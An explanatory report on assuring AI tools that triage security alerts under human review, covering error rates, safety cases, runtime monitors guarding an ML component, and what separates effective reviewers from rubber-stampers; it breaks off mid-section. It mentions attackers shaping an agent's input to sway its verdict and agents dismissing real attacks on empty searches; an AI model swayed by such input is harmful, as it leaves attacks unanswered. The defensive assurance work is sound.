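# Assurance of AI Tools That Triage Security Alerts Under Human Review

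## How AI tools triage security alerts

A security operations centre is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's networks and respond to signs of attack. The team spends much of its day on alerts, which are notices from a detection rule or a statistical model that some recorded activity may be malicious. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and picking out the few that matter is called triage. AI systems do a growing share of this work. A triage tool ranks alerts, labels them malicious or benign, or closes them. Its label for an alert is called a verdict, and the human analyst whose job is to check the verdict is called the reviewer.

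Assurance means showing that a system is fit for a stated use, with evidence that an outsider can inspect. For a triage tool under human review, this means showing that the tool and reviewer together miss few enough real attacks. This is hard to show, partly because of how alerts normally move through the security operations centre.

### The path of one alert

Suppose an employee's account signs in at 3 a.m. from a city where it has never appeared. The sign-in service logs the account, time, network address and device. A detector, which may be a hand-written rule or a machine-learning model, compares this log record with the account's past activity and raises an alert.

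The alert and the raw records both go to a central log system, usually a security information and event management (SIEM) system. NSA (2025) describes such systems as collecting, aggregating and correlating log data. Some detectors run inside the SIEM, while others run in separate products that send it finished alerts.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reproduces an alert of this kind from Sophos, a company that runs a security operations centre for many customers. The alert is titled "Unfamiliar sign-in properties" and has a severity of 0.75. Its other fields give the rule that fired, the time, the customer and the "entities" involved (accounts, machines or addresses). This information is not enough to tell whether the employee is travelling or a thief has the password.

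Software then removes duplicates and groups alerts that share an entity into an incident, before the triage tool adds its score or verdict. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) sharply distinguish detection, which produces alerts, from screening, which sorts existing alerts. Triage tools do the screening, so they cannot find an attack that set off no detector. Any attacks they miss are in addition to those the detectors missed.

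The reviewer, typically a junior ("tier-1") analyst, opens the alert, looks up context and either closes it or escalates it for deeper work. At Sophos, escalating an alert means adding it to an investigation, a file of related alerts and logs that goes to the customer with suggested remedies. Triage there usually takes between one and sixteen minutes. An alert that isn't added to an investigation is immediately labeled "benign", so the label reflects the analyst's decision, which may be wrong.

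"Benign" also covers several different situations. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) separates four: the behaviour was suspicious but expected (the employee really is travelling), the rule was flawed, the data were wrong, or the evidence was insufficient to tell. The last is a problem for a tool with only two verdicts, because it has to choose one without enough evidence.

### Classifiers and agents

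The older kind of triage tool learns from analysts' past decisions. For each new alert, the Sophos system, AACT, calculates the share of similar alerts that analysts investigated over the last day, week and month, both at that customer and across all customers. It does the same for the accounts and machines involved, keeping the highest rate among them, and adds a few other facts, such as the time since the customer last had an alert in that category. A gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely an analyst is to investigate the alert.

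If analysts have closed nearly every unfamiliar-sign-in alert at this customer in the past month, the three-in-the-morning alert scores low. If somebody investigated the same account yesterday, the score rises. An address that is dangerous this week may be harmless next week, so it helps that the model uses analysts' recent decisions about an address instead of having to memorise it. New decisions enter the counts within five minutes.

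*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a similar but larger system. It retrains every week on the grades that customers' analysts gave to past incidents, and it grades new incidents every fifteen minutes. The grades are true positive, false positive and benign positive (real but harmless activity). If the alerts within a training incident have different grades, the incident gets the majority grade, and a tie counts as a true positive.

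The main weakness of both systems is that they predict what an analyst would do. If a centre's analysts have wrongly dismissed a certain kind of alert for a year, a classifier trained on their work will dismiss it too, and more consistently than they did. Turcotte and colleagues list wrong labels as a limitation. They say customers report most of them before the next training run, though a wrong label can distort the live counts in the meantime.

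The newer kind of tool is an agent built on a large language model, which runs its own searches before giving a verdict. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes one commercial product. The agent first looks at the alert's details and stops there if the risk seems low. Otherwise it checks addresses and file fingerprints against threat intelligence, looks up when each entity first and last appeared, and reconstructs which program started which. It then plans further searches based on what it has found. An investigation takes about a minute on average and twenty at most, and produces a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level, an explanation and a timeline of the steps.

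CORTEX, Wei and colleagues' system, splits this work among several agents. One picks the relevant line of inquiry, others query logs and user records, and the last writes the report. If any line of inquiry points to escalation, CORTEX escalates the alert.

An agent doesn't need a local history of decisions to learn from, and it leaves a record that a reviewer can read. However, its verdict depends on which searches it runs. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found that agents were much more likely to dismiss a real attack when their searches returned nothing. An empty result shows only that the specific search had no matches. For the sign-in alert, a search under a slightly wrong account name would return nothing, as would a search on an innocent account.

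### Three ways of using a person

In the arrangement that gives the tool the least authority, it only orders the queue, and the reviewer works down from the top and decides every alert. This is safe if the reviewer reaches the bottom, but according to *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), incidents arrive far faster than a typical centre can triage them. Ranking an alert low then has much the same effect as closing it, without anyone having decided to do so.

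In the second arrangement, the tool recommends a verdict on each alert and a person makes the decision. Freitas and Gharib's system works this way because, they argue, a fully automatic response would need about 99% confidence to avoid shutting down important equipment by mistake, and models often cannot reach that level. How well this arrangement protects against errors depends on how consistently the reviewer looks at the evidence before agreeing with the tool.

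The third is automatic closure, in which the tool closes the alerts it judges benign and only the rest reach a person. In AACT, the operator sets a threshold, and alerts that score below it never enter the analysts' queue. A higher threshold closes more alerts but misses more attacks. Microsoft documents a language-model agent that divides the work the same way. It resolves what it judges to be false alarms and leaves incidents open for an analyst when it judges the alert malicious. The agent is on general release for emails that users report as suspicious, and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts.

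A single product can be used in more than one of these arrangements. Google's *Agentic Automation* explains that the agent's verdict and confidence score can drive later steps in a playbook, a scripted series of automated actions, so the customer's script determines how much happens on the verdict alone. TechInformed's *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that the agent supports alert closure while analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions". Closing an alert may not count as one of these, since it has no visible effect.

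*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, from 0 (fully manual) to 4 (fully autonomous). In its alert workflow, tools at Levels 2 and 3 dismiss false positives by themselves, yet the analysts are still described as "in-the-loop". The same term would fit a centre where a person opens every alert, so it is of limited help to an assessor, who learns more by asking which alerts a person opens before they are closed.

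### Counting the errors

A triage tool can go wrong in two ways. A missed attack, or false negative, is a real attack that the tool labels benign or closes. A false alarm, or false positive, is a benign alert that the tool labels malicious. (Security staff also use "false alarm" for the original alert, when a detector fires on harmless activity. Here it means the tool's error.)

Four rates follow from these:

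- Recall is the share of attack alerts that the tool flags.
- The miss rate is the remainder, 100% minus recall.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of benign alerts that the tool flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks.

The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse, but a tool with a low false-alarm rate can still have low precision. For example, if 10 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, a tool with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 9 of the attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 benign alerts. Only about 8% of the alerts it flags are attacks, which is its precision.

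| | Attacks | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |

Precision is therefore 9 out of 109, or about 8%. A reviewer opens twelve flagged alerts for each real attack, even though the tool errs on only one benign alert in a hundred. In general, writing *b* for the base rate (the share of all alerts that are attacks):

precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *b*))

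When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about detectors in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms if so few were real, so low precision can also reduce recall.

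The severity of the problem depends on where in the pipeline alerts are counted. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one working centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that base rate, the tool in the example would have a precision below 1%. At Sophos, after filtering, analysts placed 161,886 of 1,202,868 alerts (13%) in investigations. If all of those were attacks, which they surely were not, the same tool would have a precision of about 93%. Without the base rate, readers can infer very little from a precision figure about how the tool would perform elsewhere.

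Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of a triage tool. The tool in the example classifies 98.99% of alerts correctly, but a tool that closed every alert unread would score higher, at 99.9%.

### When a closure is wrong

Reviewers find false alarms in the normal course of work, when they open an alert, find no attack, and record the error. Most missed attacks don't come to light this way. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so the attack can continue undetected. A wrong closure also looks the same in the logs as a correct one. The error is discovered only if the attacker triggers another alert, a customer notices something odd, or the damage becomes obvious, and someone then traces the problem back to the original alert.

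The worked example shows how good the tool's record can look in the meantime. Of the 9,891 alerts it did not flag, only one was an attack. A vendor could truthfully say that 99.99% of the tool's closures were correct, even though it missed one attack in ten.

Tools that learn from analysts face a further problem. Once a tool closes an alert, no analyst labels it, and if the closure served as a label, the tool would be learning from its own predictions. Sophos addresses both problems by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, covering every category of alert, and by keeping the tool's other closures out of the training data. Turcotte and colleagues use this sample to estimate a false-negative rate of 1.36% over six months. They add that in all but two cases, the security events behind the missed alerts also produced other alerts, which the tool handled correctly.

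Sampling of this kind is probably the best routine check available, but it can miss attacks. If a centre re-examined a random 500 of the 9,891 closures in the example, it would have about a 5% chance of including the one missed attack, and the analyst would then have to recognise it. The sample directly measures disagreement between tool and analyst, so the estimate omits any attack that deceives both. Both events that Sophos missed outright came from alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

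At a hospital or a power company, such a mistake can harm more than data and finances. Mohsin and colleagues list healthcare and critical infrastructure among the sectors where even a minor security incident can have dire consequences. Security operations centres in these sectors may monitor operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, as well as the office network. If an alert about a real intruder is closed unread, the intruder has until somebody notices to reach the systems that hold drug records or open circuit breakers. False alarms are also risky, because the response may take a machine offline while a patient or a substation depends on it. Both missed intrusions and false alarms are therefore safety concerns for these operators, and a tool that closes alerts without human review has become part of their safety protection.

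## The safety case for a triage tool

Engineers in several industries have to write a safety case for any equipment that becomes part of a plant's safety protection. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A hospital or a power company could ask for one before it relies on a triage tool. The method is sixty years old and most of it applies to triage tools, but engineers developed it for machines that nobody was deliberately trying to fool.

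### Where safety cases come from

British nuclear regulation adopted safety cases in 1965. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) links the decision to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The decision was part of a move away from detailed rules. The regulator would set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant best, would work out how to meet them. Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters: the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire (1987) and the Clapham rail accident (1988), offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion (1988), and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017.

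Safety cases did not at first include an explicit argument. The requirement to explain how a system's design, checks and tests combine to make it safe dates from the 1970s, according to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). In the 1990s engineers began to set out this argument as a tree, with a claim about the whole system at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Two notations for drawing the tree, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), emerged at about that time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

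Building the safety case starts with hazard analysis. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and its risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers first try to eliminate each hazard. Where they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Under British regulation, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner can stop reducing it when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

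### What can go wrong

Two searches of a large preprint archive, covering triage tools and machine-learning intrusion detectors, found general methods but no published safety case for a triage tool. A vendor or security centre may well hold one privately.

The closest published example to a triage tool is probably the wildfire alert system in Habli and colleagues' work. A neural network on a satellite detects fires in images and alerts a ground station. The analysis found two hazards: the emergency services miss a real fire, or they respond to a fire that doesn't exist and are unavailable for a real one. Both hazards led to numerical requirements. The service has to identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, locate them to within 200 metres, and inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. It must raise no more false alerts than the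 existing service, which averages 52 a month.

The 95% applies only to fires that the satellite imaged. A requirement for a triage tool would likewise cover only attacks that raised an alert.

The two broad hazards of a triage tool are an unanswered attack and a harmful response to a false alarm. To find how they could arise, an analyst can follow an alert through the pipeline and ask at each step what happens if the output is wrong, late or missing. Safety-case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) of Adelard, a London consultancy, include this kind of walkthrough. The walkthrough produces at least six entries for the hazard log, the running list of hazards and the measures against them.

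| Hazard | How it arises | A measure against it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool closes a real attack | Wrong training labels or a poor choice of searches lead to a "benign" verdict | Allow automatic closure only for kinds of alert with a good record, and re-examine a sample |
| The tool ranks a real attack too low for anyone to read it | More alerts arrive than reviewers can open | Move any alert to the top of the queue after a fixed wait |
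| The tool reads missing log data as the absence of an attack | A log source has stopped, or a search uses the wrong account name | Confirm that the source is live, and allow a verdict of "insufficient evidence" |
| An attacker shapes the tool's input | Alerts contain data that the attacker supplied and may have written to influence the verdict | Give reviewers the raw records as well as the tool's summary |
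| The reviewer is overloaded | Alerts surge, or a shift is short of staff | Cap the alerts per reviewer and call in help above the cap |
| An automatic response stops a vital service | A wrong "malicious" verdict sets off a script that disconnects a machine | Deny the tool permission to act on listed equipment |

Missing logs, attacker-supplied input and overload are causes of an unanswered attack, but they have their own rows because each needs a different remedy. It is hard to prove that the list is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this about hazard analysis in general, and ask for evidence that qualified people have used all reasonable means to find the hazards. For a hospital, these people should include the analysts who work the queue, a specialist in the type of model, and someone who knows which machines keep patients alive.

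### A worked sketch

Suppose a hospital group runs its own security operations centre. (The figures here are invented.) A triage tool built on a language model receives up to 600 alerts a day and recommends a verdict on each. Three reviewers are on duty at all hours. For each alert, one of them opens it and makes the decision, so no alert is closed automatically.

In GSN the claims are called goals, and the case opens with the broadest of them:

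- Goal G1: at this hospital group, with at most 600 alerts a day and at least three reviewers on duty, the tool and the reviewers together miss no more than 2% of attack alerts. An alert counts as missed unless a reviewer escalates it within an hour.
- Context: the network and its log sources, the exact version and settings of the tool, and a definition of "attack alert" that investigators can apply afterwards.
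- Assumption: other systems deal with attacks that raise no alert.
- Strategy: argue separately over the tool, the reviewers, the two in combination, and change over time.

The goal should state the workload because the rest of the case depends on it. If each review takes five minutes, 600 alerts a day need 50 hours of work, and three reviewers on duty around the clock supply 72. If each takes eight minutes, the alerts need 80 hours and the queue never clears. A software update that made the tool's explanations longer could therefore falsify G1 without changing any verdicts. The one-hour limit makes the goal cover ranking as well, because an attack left unread at the bottom of the queue for longer than that counts as missed.

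The 2% figure is the risk owner's choice. An easier claim would be that the tool and reviewers together miss no more attacks than analysts did without the tool. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that AI evaluation often relies on such comparisons, even though nobody certified the human or automated system used as the baseline. A hospital that had been missing a quarter of its attack alerts could truthfully make the comparative claim and still be in danger.

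Four narrower goals support G1. Each needs evidence, which GSN calls a solution. Each also has defeaters, specific reasons why the claim might be false or its evidence insufficient.

**Claim G2** is that, on the kinds of alert this site receives, the tool recommends "benign" for at most 10% of attack alerts and withholds a verdict when a log search fails. The evidence would include tests on recorded attacks and a re-examined sample of the alerts that the tool labelled benign. Engineers should also switch off a log source and count how often the tool still recommends "benign". One defeater is that the recorded attacks came from other networks, so the result may not hold at this one. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the link between evidence and claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a series of real intrusions at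 the hospital whose alerts the tool labelled benign.

**G3, the reviewers.** At the full stated workload, reviewers correct at least 80% of the tool's wrong "benign" verdicts on attack alerts. This claim needs a definition of effective review, including what a reviewer must look at before agreeing with the tool. The evidence would come from controlled experiments with analysts, planted alerts in the live queue, and records of which logs the reviewers opened. A defeater is that planted alerts look slightly odd, so reviewers recognise them and take more care than usual.

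**G4** covers the tool and reviewers together, and claims that reviewers catch 80% of the attacks this tool misses. If they do, the joint miss rate is 20% of 10%, or 2%, and G1 is true. But if those attacks are also hard for people to recognize, and reviewers catch only half of them, the joint miss rate is 5%. Supporting G4 requires a catch rate measured on the tool's own errors, because errors invented by a test designer may be easier to spot. A shared source of error would be a defeater. If an incomplete log causes the tool to misclassify an attack, a reviewer who reads the same log or the tool's summary will probably make the same mistake.

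**G5, change.** G2, G3 and G4 remain true as the tool, the network, the staff and the attackers change. The evidence would be version records, repeat tests after every update, a continuing programme of planted alerts and sampled closures, and an alarm for days with more than 600 alerts. One defeater comes from Lee and colleagues, who note that many AI applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. After such an update, the hospital's evidence might no longer apply to the tool it is using.

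G1 covers only missed attacks. The other hazard is a stopped service, and the hospital can remove most of it by denying the tool's account permission to disconnect clinical equipment. The evidence is a test in which the account tries to disconnect the equipment and fails. A defeater is a script that runs under another account with wider permissions. A reviewer could still disconnect a ventilator's network link on the tool's bad advice, so a full case would need a separate goal for false alarms. A first draft of this case would have many goals that still lack support. GSN marks these with a hollow diamond, as *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes.

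CAE would divide the same reasoning into slightly different parts. In G3, the claim is that reviewers correct 80% of the wrong verdicts, the evidence is the record of planted alerts, and the argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. CAE also has a place for a side claim, which must be true for the rule to work. Here it would be that planted alerts are as hard to judge as the attacks the tool misses. Writing the side claim down is useful because somebody then has to find evidence for it.

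### The hospital, the model and the monitor

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli and colleagues developed at the University of York, starts at a higher level than the sketch. It links an ethical argument, an argument about the whole system, and arguments about the AI models inside it, which may be general-purpose or trained for one task.

The ethical argument covers who benefits and who carries the risk. At the hospital, the group saves analysts' time, while patients bear much of the harm from a missed intrusion. That may be acceptable if analysts use the saved time to find more attacks, but the safety case would have to show that they do. Habli and colleagues also treat people's freedom to disagree with an AI system as a safety matter, because human oversight is a weak control where staff don't feel safe to object. G3 would therefore need evidence about the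 workplace as well as the reviewers' skill. If managers count every override as lost time, reviewers who do well in an experiment may not do as well on the job.

For the whole system, the York pattern requires a claim about behaviour outside the stated operating conditions as well as inside them. The sketch has no claim about behaviour outside them. Its top goal doesn't apply on a day with 900 alerts, which could easily be the day of a serious attack. To fill this gap, the sketch would need a further goal that the centre notices when it has left its stated conditions and switches to a fallback, such as calling in staff.

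For models trained for one task, the pattern traces each hazard into the model's training. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can injure the patient. The first version recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The engineers added a penalty for such changes to the training objective and adjusted the model's inputs, which reduced the figure to 8%. A developer of a triage classifier could similarly penalize the model more heavily in training for closing alerts about real attacks on clinical systems. A hospital that buys a finished agent usually can't change its training, so it has to manage the hazard through settings, staffing and external checks.

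The Adelard templates offer a design for external checks. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote them for Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, with autonomous vehicles and surveillance drones in mind. They start from the position that engineers often can't show a machine-learning component to be reliable enough by itself. A simpler monitor therefore watches the component and triggers a recovery action when something looks wrong. It has three kinds of guard, and each has a plausible counterpart for a triage tool:

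- An environment guard checks whether conditions match those in which the component was tested. It would trip when a log source goes silent or a new kind of alert appears.
- A health guard looks for signs that the component is unstable. One technique makes small changes to the input and counts how often the answer changes.
- A behaviour guard checks outputs against fixed limits. It would trip if the tool labelled an alert from an intensive-care network benign without having searched that network's logs.

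The recovery action could be to withhold the tool's recommendation and have the reviewer investigate from the raw records. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against setting the threshold for recovery too low. In the sketch, if a low threshold tripped the guards on one alert in five and each of those alerts took ten extra minutes, it would add 20 hours of review a day to the existing 50, leaving two hours to spare. Bloomfield and colleagues also keep machine learning out of the guards in their example, because guards need to be easier to verify than the component they monitor.

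The templates give less guidance on the role of people. Bloomfield and colleagues list the combined role of humans, AI and software among the issues they have not fully addressed. So G3 and G4 have no template to follow, although a claim of safety "under human review" depends on them most.

### How sure can anyone be of the top goal?

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby try to make the reasoning in such cases stricter. Many safety cases have steps where the lower claims only suggest the higher one. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be. The sketch's step from G2–G5 to G1 is not deductive. It needs a side claim that these four goals cover every way the miss rate could exceed 2%, and the sketch omits, for instance, an escalated alert that never reaches the person who should act on it.

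They also ask more of evidence. It has to be more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false. One measure of this, for a claim *c* and evidence *e*, is:

weight = (P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose the evidence for G3 is that reviewers agreed with the tool on 98% of alerts. If they check carefully and the tool is usually right, the probability of agreement that high might be 0.9. If they approve everything unread, it is close to 1. The weight is then about −0.05, so the agreement figure does not support G3. Suppose instead that reviewers caught most of a batch of planted alerts, an outcome with probability 0.5 if G3 is true and 0.05 if it is false. The weight is then about 0.8. These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise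 against putting numbers on them. Rating them as low, medium or high is enough to show the problem with the agreement figure.

A risk owner may still want a single number for confidence in the whole case. That number is the probability that G1 is true, which is different from the 2% miss rate in G1. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are wrong one time in twenty. The forecaster predicts sun, and our confidence in that prediction is 95%.

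An assessor can calculate overall confidence in a safety case by estimating confidence in each part and multiplying the estimates. This is valid if every step is deductive and the parts are independent. If some steps aren't deductive, the assessor can add up the doubts instead (a part with 95% confidence has 5% doubt), which gives a cautious upper limit on the total doubt. Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a fragment of a case about cyber misuse of an AI model. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment's claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts.

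The hospital's case would be larger. With twelve independent pieces of evidence and 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be 54%. To reach 95% overall, each piece would need 99.6%. It is hard to see what could justify 99.6% confidence that last year's recorded attacks resemble next year's. Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on the structure of the argument, and that several different lines of support for one claim might give higher confidence. That is a reason to test the reviewers in more than one way, though the gain would be smaller than it looks if the tests shared a weakness, such as analysts knowing they are being watched.

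More elaborate calculations haven't solved the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for quantifying confidence in safety cases, slightly altered the proposers' own examples, and got implausible results from every one. Practitioners also seem to distrust such calculations. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods to numbers, and the most common methods were peer review, searching for defeaters, and checklists. The interviewers drew the sample from their own professional contacts, so it may not represent the whole field.

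One compromise is to count defeaters, for example "11 out of 14 resolved". Diemert and colleagues point out that such a count isn't a probability and that nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. A developer can also improve the count by listing easy defeaters. A certifier would learn more from the three that are still open, who accepted them and why. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly call a case indefeasible when its builders have searched thoroughly for doubts, no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, and somebody has made a conscious decision about each doubt that is left.

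Statistics are still useful in the safety case when a claim contains a number, as G1 does, because they can be used to calculate how strongly test results support that number. The calculation accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for the possibility that the wrong test was used.

### Paper safety

A safety case can have all these parts and still be useless. Critics use "paper safety" for a case written after the design is finished, to confirm a decision already made. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. According to Habli and colleagues, the review that followed highlighted how safety cases can decay into a bureaucratic exercise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) records the related criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are very difficult to write and review.

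Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They direct the charge at much recent work on advanced AI, in which developers test a finished model, find no dangerous behaviour and argue that they can therefore release it. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, likewise recommends improving the process rather than introducing new notations or tools, and wants people writing a safety case to look for ways the system may *not* be safe.

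This is awkward for a hospital, which usually buys a triage tool after it has been developed. The hospital can ask the vendor which hazards the developers considered and what training choices they made in response. It also still has design decisions of its own, including which alerts the tool may close, what the tool's account may access, how many reviewers work each shift and which raw records they see. In the sketch, the hazard analysis led to the removal of a permission, and the workload calculation set a minimum number of staff. A certifier could ask for the dated hazard log entries that led to changes like these. If there are none, the safety case was probably written only to meet a documentation requirement.

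The reply describes good practice well, but it doesn't establish that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence on this is lacking, and industries have adopted the method largely because it looks sensible. For a triage tool, it is fair to conclude that a safety case is a good way to organise evidence and expose gaps, but having one shouldn't count as evidence in itself.

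### An opponent who looks for the gaps

A more basic objection is that attackers can adapt to the tool's weaknesses. An engineer can often estimate how valves will fail from how they failed in the past, because valves don't search the plant for weak points as intruders do. Suppose the tool meets the 10% limit in G2, but all of its misses are of one uncommon kind of attack, which it never catches. The test result is accurate, but an attacker who discovers the pattern and uses only that kind of attack will be missed every time. An average over past attacks is a safe guide only if future attackers choose their methods as past ones did, and a tool that many organisations use gives them a reason to choose differently.

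Even in ordinary safety engineering, a safety case has to account for attackers. Bloomfield and Netkachova, writing about safety systems in general, call a safety case that leaves out security incomplete and unconvincing. Engineers have responded with security assurance cases, which have the same structure of claims and evidence but can be organised around threats. In this approach, engineers list the threats, then argue that the system withstands each one. Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020) reviewed 51 papers on these cases in *Security Assurance Cases* and describe the approach as one of several.

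For the hospital, this would mean rewriting G2 so that the 10% limit applies separately to every kind of attack on a threat list. The tool in the example would then visibly fail the limit for the kind that always fools it. This approach requires more testing, since each kind of attack needs enough tests of its own. It also assumes that the list contains all relevant threats, which no one can prove. The objection therefore still applies, but it now concerns an explicit list that an assessor can examine and an expert can challenge by naming a missing threat.

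The hospital can build on existing methods. *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, 2023) shows how to go through an existing safety case and find where malicious intent calls for changes. For cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment, *Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS* combines structured threat analysis with formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about a model of the system, to find sequences of attack steps and turn them into parts of a GSN argument. This approach might work for the network around a triage tool, but it is less promising for the language model inside, because Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large general-purpose neural networks.

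Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) examined the move from safety cases to security cases. They found that writing a security case fits typical security evaluation and also benefits training and an organisation's memory. There is little evidence, however, that security cases work. Mohamad and colleagues judged the literature's practical guidance immature and its validation insufficient, and only 12 of the 51 papers they reviewed had an author from industry.

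Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase may be the most useful idea for a triage tool. It is an argument that the top claim is false, and the hospital can assign it to a separate team. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed, much as an attacker needs only one way in. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend challengers from outside the developer's organisation. At the hospital, people with experience of real intrusions would have a few weeks with a copy of the tool to find a kind of attack that both the tool and the reviewers let through. If they had the skill and time to find one but didn't, that would meaningfully support G1. Because attackers keep learning, the result needs a date, and G5 needs a plan for repeating the exercise.

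## What distinguishes checking from rubber-stamping

The hospital's safety case relies heavily on G3, the claim that reviewers correct at least 80% of the tool's wrong "benign" verdicts on attack alerts. To test G3, an assessor needs a definition of effective review that separates a reviewer who checks verdicts from one who just approves them. Both open the alert, press the same button and usually agree with the tool because it is usually right, so they look much alike from outside.

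### A definition based on harm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity whose goal is to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when something needs correcting. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The framework came out of a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in the summer of 2025, attended by researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy.

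"Deliberate" means that the organisation has given someone the job and trained them for it. If an analyst happens to find an intruder after reopening an old alert out of curiosity, the hospital has been lucky and can't count this as a safeguard.

Under this definition, the minutes a reviewer spends and the comments they write matter only if they help prevent harm. Harm takes a long time to count because serious intrusions are rare and a missed one can stay hidden for months, so an assessor needs a measure that is available sooner. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest measuring how well people detect and override erroneous outputs in the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*. For a triage tool, this is a reasonable substitute for counting harm, as long as an override leads to a response.

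Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do reliably. For example, the tool withholds a verdict because a log search failed, and the reviewer investigates from scratch. This only works if the tool can detect when it has reached its limit. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that systems will pass unusual cases to a person.

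In error detection, the reviewer has to notice, without being prompted, that a confident verdict from the tool is wrong. G3 is a claim about error detection.

The most demanding is synergy, in which reviewers correct the wrong verdicts and leave the right ones alone well enough that people and tool together do better than either would alone. Suppose the hospital's analysts would miss 5% of attack alerts working without the tool, and the tool by itself misses 10%. If reviewers bring the joint miss rate down to 6%, they are detecting errors, but the analysts would have missed fewer attacks without the tool. The 2% limit in G1 would require synergy, at least on missed attacks.

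### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions a person must meet for their oversight to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They call the person effective if and only if all four hold.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A reviewer has it if they can reverse a verdict and set off a response in time to matter. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give control, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An "escalate" button that files a ticket nobody reads in time would be another. If the tool closes alerts automatically, reviewers have no causal power over those alerts unless they can find and reopen them. Managers can also remove causal power informally. EDPS reports that employment advisers in Poland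 could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

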